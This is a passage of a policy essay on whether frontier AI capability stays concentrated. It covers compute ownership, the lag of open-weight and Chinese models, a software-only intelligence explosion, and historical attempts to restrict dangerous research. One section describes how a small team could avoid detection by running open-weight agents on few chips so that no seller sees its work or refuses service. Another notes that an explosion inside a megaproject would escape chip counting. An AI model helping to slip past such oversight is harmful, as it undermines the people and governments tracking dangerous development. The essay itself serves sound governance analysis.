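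Mirendil, a San Francisco start-up founded by former employees of Anthropic and other AI companies, offers a test case. In October 2026 it announced that one researcher working with agents had pretrained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) reports that agents wrote more than 99% of the code and that computing, including the agents' own use, cost less than $10 million. In Mirendil's comparison of five models, this one came second at predicting code in seven outside projects. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明* (杨, 2026) says the training data was all public, with no distillation.

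One person did work that usually takes a large team, but used many chips. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million would rent about 2,300 H100s for 90 days. Mirendil concludes that the bottleneck is moving from expert staff to compute, data and judgement, and it has acted on this view. In August it signed a cloud deal with Google worth over $100 million, according to 智东西's *狂揽80亿！前Anthropic员工押注RSI，谷歌英伟达都投了* (2026), and in November it raised $1 billion.

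A team looking for a new idea might need far less computing power than Mirendil, which wanted to build a competitive model. The team could buy agents from a leading company, as many programmers do. Chip records wouldn't reveal the team, but the seller could see what the agents were working on and refuse service. To avoid that, the team could run an open-weight model on a few dozen rented chips or fewer, too few to attract attention.

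The nanoGPT results suggest that an open-weight model might be good enough. After 24 hours, the open-weight Kimi K3 had closed 24% of the gap to the human record, compared with 41% for Fable 5. A team using the weaker model would be at a disadvantage, but it could let its agents run for longer. The argument that agents push small teams back towards large clusters therefore holds for teams that need hundreds of agents or large experiments, but is much weaker for a team that can test its idea on a few chips.

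### A software-only intelligence explosion

If AI agents could do all AI research, they might improve the AI they run on, which would then do research even faster. A software-only intelligence explosion is a version of this loop in which algorithms and data improve very quickly while the number of chips stays the same. Researchers disagree about whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

The usual model, which Ho sets out for Epoch AI, relates the efficiency of AI software to all the research effort so far:

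efficiency ∝ (total research effort)^*r*

Doubling the total effort doubles efficiency if *r* is 1 and quadruples it if *r* is 2. The loop speeds up when *r* is above 1.

To see why, suppose that AI researchers need 12 months to double the total research effort so far. Efficiency then rises by a factor of 2^*r*, and the same chips can run 2^*r* times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so it needs 12 × 2 ÷ 2^*r* months. (For simplicity, the number of AI researchers rises only at the end of each doubling.)

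| *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that these estimates are too low because they are based on the older estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. With Ho's tenfold figure and the same research effort, *r* would roughly double (ln 10 is about 2.1 times ln 3), and an explosion would look much more likely.

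But this calculation attributes all of the fall to researchers. If much of it came from using a few scale-dependent improvements in ever larger training runs, extra researchers without extra chips would achieve much less. The true *r* would be lower, and compute would become a bottleneck. Experiments are a second bottleneck, because ideas have to be tested at full size. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small runs but fail in large ones, and Magic found the same.

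People who expect an explosion reply that a huge number of very capable AI researchers might find methods people have missed, including some that help a lot without more training compute. They might also get around the bottleneck by improving the data. For example, agents could write better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which may not require larger runs. Ho thinks such methods are probably hard to find, or people would have found them already, but admits that theory can't rule them out.

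Ho leans towards thinking that compute will hold the loop back, but still sees about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year. Josephson similarly thinks the speed of the loop depends on how easily AI systems can find advances that work only at scale.

An explosion of this kind would probably begin inside a megaproject, and counting the project's chips wouldn't reveal it. After a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, a capability that had needed 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^21, which a single H100 could perform in about a month.

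## Whether frontier capability has stayed concentrated

As far as the public record shows, no small team has turned a cheap discovery into the world's best model, which is some evidence that small teams can't. An overseer also needs to know how quickly others catch up and who can use the chips. Others may match each new ability within months, and the few firms that own most of the chips may rent them to anyone who pays.

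### Who reaches the frontier first

The best long record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. Every model to lead it since 2023 was American, as Epoch AI found. In the data that Epoch AI used on September 1, 2026, 18 models had set a new overall record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI built 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so "American" partly means American-owned.)

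Later evidence also suggests that frontier capability has stayed concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October was still much worse at hacking than closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. By December, only two models had broken into the UK AI Security Institute's better-protected test network, both made by OpenAI.

No newly founded small lab has led the index. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2025, released two models in July 2026. The better one scored 150.2, about what GPT-5 had scored eleven months earlier and 12 points below the record. xAI, founded in 2023, came within a point of the record with Grok 4 in July 2025, but Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to keep about 160,000 H100s busy for 90 days. Anthropic set its first record in February 2024, three years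 after it started. New companies can therefore reach the frontier, but xAI and Anthropic raised billions of dollars and used large clusters to do it.

The index includes only models with enough public test results, so it would leave out a lab that releases nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, and a new kind of AI that can't yet do much with language. Big companies could keep setting every record until just before Byrnes's scenario happened, so the 18 records are only weak evidence against it.

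### How far behind the others are

A follower's model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leader. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three other ways to compare them: match the follower's model with the leader that scored just above it, the leader that scored just below it, or a line fitted through all the leaders.

Kimi K3, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, scored 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro, just above it at 158.6, had come out 4.4 months earlier, and GPT-5.3 Codex, just below it at 156.2, had come out 5.3 months earlier. The fitted line had passed 157.3 about 5.1 months before Kimi K3's release. The score is also uncertain, with Epoch AI's 90% range running from 154.7 to 159.7, a distance the frontier took about four months to cover.

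Two government bodies also measure how far models lag behind the frontier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute gave its first public estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Measured by | Published | Follower and skill | Lag |
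|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | Models that run on one gaming chip | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Data from 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models, general ability | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
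| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the numbers disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for catching up. For its May 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day and asked when the leading model had last been not significantly better. That counts near-ties as catching up. If the follower has to score higher outright, the lag is six months, not four. The average gap was 8 points, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the gap is worth

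8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

of progress.

CAISI's eight-month figure is also for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whereas the open-weight average follows whichever model is best. Epoch AI's index shows a similar gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored within a point of GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier. But Moonshot had released a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out.

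#### Public and private tests

The choice of tests matters more. CAISI treats models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, then converts each model's θ to a points scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day earlier, got 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

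V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 60%. The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and those who are behind do it more.

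The gap between a developer's figures and an outsider's can be larger still. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws. Two months later, Epoch AI's broader measure of hacking skill put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

#### Short and long tasks

Followers lag further behind when a task has many steps. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

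Kimi K3 did better, reaching step 17 on average in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. That three-month lag is the relevant figure for a government worried about a single success, but Kimi K3 hadn't yet caught up at carrying out attacks reliably. When asked to write exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

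#### Models that nobody outside has seen

Every lag in the table starts from the day a developer released its model, or at least let outsiders test it. The developer has usually had the model for some time by then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. It also estimates that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before Anthropic released Fable 5. Followers hold models back too, but probably not for as long. Unreleased models, like benchmark tuning, therefore make the lag look shorter than it is. AISI notes a small bias the other way, since it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

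A model that is half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its code, but users had not yet received the updates.

### Whether the followers are gaining

AISI's tests suggest that open-weight models are catching up in hacking, with the lag shrinking from the 6 to 10 months found for models from most of 2025. Most other estimates of the hacking lag are similar to AISI's current range. For example, The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research puts it at about 5.7 months. But the lag on Epoch AI's general measure grew slightly, from three months to four.

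Cloutier and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argue that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. An open-weight model took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and no open-weight model passed it for six months. Measured against GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than half. Matching the model that opened an era is also easier than matching the frontier, which has advanced by then. Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, but they say they still prefer Fable for daily work.

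A lag in months can also shrink while the gap in ability grows. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag means a gap of 4.7 points. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guesses that Kimi K3 is about six months behind and adds that "the months are denser now".

In September 2026 Xiaomi, better known for phones and electric cars, took the lead among open-weight models. Its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That score tied with xAI's Grok 4.7, released the same day, and beat DeepSeek V4.1 Pro by ten points (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*).

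Xiaomi's case shows that a newcomer can get near the frontier quickly, but not that a small team can. Xiaomi reported spending $2.62 million on reinforcement learning for the model in under six days. If all of that went on H100 chips at $2 an hour each, the work used at least 9,000 of them at once. A cloud provider or an inspector could hardly have missed it.

#### Running a model at home

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with the best models that fit on one gaming chip, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Such a chip can hold about 40 billion parameters if they are compressed. Epoch AI drew a trend line through each group and found that the smaller models lagged the frontier by 6 to 7 months on three measures that rely on test questions, and by 12 months on a website where people vote for the answer they prefer. Votes are harder to prepare for than test questions,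 so the 12-month lag may be closer to ordinary use.

Training these models takes far more hardware than running them at home. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, one of the models that can run on a home computer, took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, equivalent to using 2,300 H100s for 90 days. Barnett warned about a gaming chip that could train a dangerous model, which is much harder than running one.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

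Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of them except Meta are large cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or about a million H100-equivalents out of 20 million. That excludes chips they rent abroad and smuggled chips, which one study put at over 100,000 in 2024. Smuggling on that scale would raise China's total noticeably but would not bring Chinese companies close to the American ones.

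Many of the biggest users of AI chips, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of them. Google and Meta use much of their own compute for other purposes, such as serving cloud customers and choosing which posts people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer was using in December 2025. The shares below assume that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then.

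| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share of the world's working AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% |

The world total is the weakest part of this calculation. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were working, and the five developers' share was about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the share was probably under half.

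That share may rise quickly. OpenAI's compute has been growing fourfold a year and the world's threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started at 20% and kept growing at those rates, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which will make it hard for them to keep up.

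Concentrated ownership helps a government find large training runs, because five companies could account for most of the chips. It doesn't help find a team that needs 320 H100s for a 10^24 FLOP run, because such a team would use one in every 50,000 of the world's working chips, and most of the world's AI compute was probably in use outside the five leading developers.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

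In April 2026, Anson Ho asked in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could stay competitive by using what they have better. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai, two leading Chinese developers, combined. Ho's main point is that a better way of using compute closes the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

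#### Inventing

Labs with few chips have a reason to try risky methods that save compute, while a company about to start an enormous training run tends to stick with what works. DeepSeek has produced several good methods under this pressure. But testing ideas also takes chips, and improvements that depend on scale favour whoever can train the largest models. The leading American companies also pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho thinks these advantages will probably help richer labs invent new methods faster.

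The transformer's history supports only part of this argument. Its inventors ran small experiments, so a shortage of compute would not have stopped them. But they worked at Google, which could afford to hire researchers like them and then use what they found.

#### Copying

Copying can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much.

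Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Even a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving. The leaders can also copy from poorer labs, most easily when those labs publish their models. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't have to do if they could learn everything they needed by copying.

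#### Distilling

Distillation favours the follower, because the leader has already paid for the stronger model. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models. Narrow skills transferred well even to the smallest, but broad knowledge needed a bigger model. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97%, and 62% on hard science questions, against R1's 72%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science.

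Ho tentatively estimates that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold. It also takes little data, as about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its use of Claude.

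Followers need access to a model to distil it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a few selected organisations, which also kept the model's answers from competitors. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain Kimi K3's poor results in writing exploits. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for exploits, which leave less to copy. Followers also need to do their own reinforcement learning, as Xiaomi did, because a model learns to handle long tasks partly from its own mistakes.

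Ho concludes that these labs probably can't make up the whole tenfold difference in compute. A fivefold saving from distillation, for example, would still leave them with half the leaders' effective compute. A big breakthrough might close the gap.

#### Why a tenfold gap means months, not years

Half a year may seem a short lag for a lab with so little compute, but a rough calculation gives about that. Suppose that leader and follower both quadruple their training compute every year, and that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess. Effective compute then grows 40-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the compute reaches the leader's present level after

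ln 10 ÷ ln 40 ≈ 0.62 years

or seven and a half months. If distillation saves the follower another factor of three, the lag falls to about four months. If efficiency improves only threefold a year and nobody distils, it is 11 months.

Most of the measured lags fall within this range. The four-month figure is probably too low, because the tenfold rate already includes some distillation. A short lag is what we would expect if compute determined who led and everyone was moving fast, so it isn't evidence that compute has stopped mattering.

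Ho expects the gap between American and Chinese labs to stay about the same or widen over the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips. The leading labs can also run more AI agents on their own research, which may help them pull further ahead.

### What would overturn each view

So far the evidence fits both the megaproject view and the view that capabilities spread fast, as the performance effect and the access effect predict. The case for megaprojects rests on who set the 18 records and how much compute those companies use. That case would be much weaker if a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute came first on private tests without having trained on a stronger model's outputs. The same result from a developer with a tenth of their compute would weaken it less. Magic's cheap model is not a counterexample, because it matched a follower's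 base model.

The case for fast diffusion depends on lags that have mostly stayed under a year since 2024. A two-year lag on private tests would overturn that case, and such a lag could appear without any change in the technology. Leading companies could keep their best models to themselves, and the few firms that publish strong open-weight models could stop. Ho points out that Alibaba has shown signs of moving to closed releases. Meta called open models the way forward in 2024, then appeared to back away from them, and later planned to offer open versions eventually. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. If these companies all kept their weights private, outsiders could still run the models already released, but they would have to train or steal any newer one.

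## Whether limits on publication and on researchers can hold

A company that keeps a model's parameters private can still lose control of the method behind it, because a method fits in a short paper or in an employee's memory. Scientists and governments have tried several times to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. How well those attempts worked matters most for the small-team route, where chip records and licences would reveal little.

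### Who gains from a published result

Researchers often defend publishing risky work by arguing that attackers would find it anyway and that defenders need to know about it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) points out that AI researchers borrowed this argument from computer security, where it is often right. A programmer who learns of a software flaw can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user. Flaws in locks can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

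Among attackers, publication mainly helps those who can use a result but couldn't have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A rough way to put it in numbers is

gain from publication = chance of being able to use the result × chance of not getting it otherwise

The percentages here are invented:

| Attacker | Could use the result | Would have got it anyway | Gain from publication |
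|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | 95% | 80% | 19% |
| Start-up with rented chips | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| Amateur | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Who benefits from a publication depends on what the researchers release. A new idea helps skilled groups that had missed it, code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own.

Defenders gain from publication only if a fix exists and can spread. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals once imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as faster scientific progress.

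They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is a good rule for a field that can act together, but a laboratory that is the only one to stay silent may lose the credit without preventing publication.

### What openness does to a race

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considered a different danger, that openness could make the race to advanced AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, so more of them stay close to the leader. In a close race, a leader that needed six extra months to make its system safe would have to give up its lead to take them.

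Openness can also help small teams. A big group has a disproportionate advantage if each group has to discover everything itself, but if everything except the last insight is public, a group's chance of finding that insight is roughly proportional to its size.

Suppose one company has 1,000 researchers and 100 small teams have ten each. If research is open and a group's chance of finishing first is proportional to its size, the small teams together have a 50% chance. If research is closed and a group's chance is instead proportional to the square of its size, the company's weight is 1,000² = 1,000,000 and the small teams' combined weight is 100 × 10² = 10,000, so their chance falls to about 1%. The square is only an illustration, but any similar rule gives the company a big advantage.

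This assumes that hardware is already plentiful. If chips are the bottleneck, Bostrom expects openness to favour whoever owns the most. He supports openness about safety methods and goals in either case.

### The physicists who tried to hide fission

Leo Szilard worried about nuclear chain reactions years before anyone knew how to start one. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

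In early 1939, just after the discovery of uranium fission, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep fission work secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" By mid-March their experiments had shown that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which might split more atoms. Fermi then reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. Niels Bohr, several American laboratories and leading British physicists also agreed to cooperate.

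Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not agree to withhold its fission results. Szilard had written in February that a cable might follow. When none came for weeks, the French assumed he had dropped the idea. The cable eventually came from a little-known refugee rather than from Fermi or Bohr. A news service had also wrongly reported that an American laboratory had made the same discovery. Joliot's group disliked secrecy, feared losing credit and funding, and doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. In April, *Nature* published their estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. Physicists in Germany and Britain promptly alerted their governments.

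A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, did better. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but it stayed secret after a senior colleague, George Pegram, made the same request. Later that year German physicists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though the secret was valuable only because the German measurement was wrong.

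In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't recognised its connection with fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers before publication. The official US history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls this voluntary system very successful. It adds that war work soon occupied most physicists, so there were hardly any papers left to review.

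Outsiders could see that physicists had stopped publishing some of their work. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

### A bomb designed from public sources

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a country with no access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive (2025) describes the experiment from partly declassified reports. Two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only public sources, and they communicated with their supervisors in writing so that nobody could give away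 an answer through a facial expression.

The physicists chose a plutonium design over the simpler design of the Hiroshima bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to follow. A weapons expert told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", and Dobson recalled that its force would have been similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

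Nobody built the bomb. Making its plutonium would have required a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, at a cost of about $60 million. Running them would have taken several hundred people, 100 tons of uranium and $10 million a year.

Twenty years of secrecy about weapon design did not stop three physicists who were new to the subject from producing a workable bomb design. Not just any three physicists could have done this, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion. US law classified their design as soon as it existed, and officials still withhold the list of public sources they used.

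### Reviewing cryptography papers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the central ideas of public-key cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, regarded the technique as classified. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers that it might be breaking arms export law. The agency's director said Meyer had acted alone.

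Hellman and two students were due to speak at a conference that October. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that Stanford's lawyer promised to defend them but added, "we can't go to jail for you". Hellman gave the students' talks himself, since a professor could cope better with a long court case, and nobody prosecuted him. Three MIT researchers had also offered to mail a description of their RSA system to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people requested it.

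The government also used secrecy orders, which ban inventors from disclosing what they have tried to patent. Under one such order, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, faced two years in prison if he described his own encryption device. After public protests, officials withdrew the order in June 1978.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, sought a law to restrict cryptography research, but it had no chance in Congress. He settled for voluntary review, in which authors could send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal and were free to ignore the agency's advice. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that about 46 papers had gone through the system. The NSA saw a security problem in two, which it resolved with the authors. The system lasted about a decade, then broke down as commercial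 uses of cryptography multiplied.

Wallerstein warned that other fields might find this hard to copy. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and an agency that understood the subject. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025. If reviewers objected to two in every 46, they would object to over 900 of those papers.

The NSA's main worry was that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through. It had already missed one at the funding stage, when it approved the grant that Ron Rivest later used to develop RSA because his proposal was too general for the reviewers to see the threat.

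Anyone with a computer could use the new methods, so the government had no scarce material to control. The NSA turned to research funding and technical standards instead. It persuaded IBM to shorten the keys in a widely used encryption standard from 64 bits to 56, which cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 2^8, or 256. Inman later said publication had done less harm than he feared. Few customers wanted strong encryption at first, and Hellman adds that many who used it made mistakes.

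### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo had reached similar results. The possibility of such a virus was therefore public knowledge before American officials had reviewed either paper.

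An advisory board to the US government recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish papers by Fouchier and Kawaoka without the details that could help someone misuse the work. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over the journals. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. Both papers were published by the end of June.

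The Dutch government did have some legal power, and it required Fouchier to get an export permit for the manuscript under European rules against the spread of weapons. He said he would never apply, then applied under protest and received the permit in April. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that a court upheld the requirement. The rules exempted basic research, but the court considered making the virus airborne "a practical goal". It added that scientists can't decide for themselves whether their work is basic. The Trench reports that an appeal court later annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, which left the question open.

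A pause on the experiments themselves held better. In January 2012, thirty-nine researchers agreed to stop making such viruses for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. The US government then began to review such proposals before funding them. Under its 2013 rules, a team could get money only if the virus it wanted to make could also arise naturally. But these policies have never covered privately funded research.

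### Scarce plutonium and plentiful designs

| Knowledge | Who came under pressure to stay silent | What became public | What was still scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | Nuclear physicists outside the dictatorships | Neutron counts and the first step towards plutonium | Heavy water, enriched uranium, plutonium |
| Bomb design, 1964–67 | Weapons laboratories, then the three physicists | Enough physics to design a simple bomb | Plutonium |
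| Cryptography, from 1976 | A few dozen academics | The central ideas | Nothing physical |
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | Two research groups and two journals | The result, then the full methods | Virus samples, secure laboratories, practical skill |

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. Secrecy about simple designs can't have done much to keep the number low, since three beginners worked one out without the secrets. The difficulty of getting plutonium and enriched uranium probably did much more.

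Limits on publication are most necessary if advanced AI needs little hardware, which is also the case where they have the worst record. If Byrnes is right that a few gaming cards are enough, many people could use a leaked training method. The closer comparison is then cryptography, where voluntary silence failed to contain the main ideas. A leaked method matters less if advanced AI takes tens of thousands of chips, because it would be useful mainly to those who already have them, just as a bomb design is useful mainly to those who already have the material.

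The nuclear comparison also has a weakness in the megaproject case. A better bomb design saves some plutonium, but a few years of progress in algorithms could cut the number of chips needed by a factor of 100. Publishing AI methods therefore makes chips less of a bottleneck.

Unusual circumstances also helped the 1940 agreement hold. German troops were overrunning France, and most of the physicists wanted the same side to win. AI researchers, by contrast, work for competing companies in countries that distrust each other.

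### What AI companies publish now

In February 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that the delay was pointless. OpenAI published the full model that November.

Leading Western companies have since shared much less about their methods, mostly to protect their lead. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic.

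This secrecy delays others, but sometimes only briefly. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid both the training method and the model's full reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1 with a detailed account of its training. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues had reproduced part of the effect on a number puzzle for about $30. Unlike DeepSeek, Pan's group needed a published method, but it had the skill to use one quickly.

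Several Chinese companies still publish detailed recipes with their models. Bostrom's paper suggests one reason: ambitious researchers prefer employers who let them build a reputation. Publishing also attracts outside developers, who may build on the company's models.

Chinese law may do little to change this. On October 16, 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts anything already public through papers or open-source releases. It would also simplify licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

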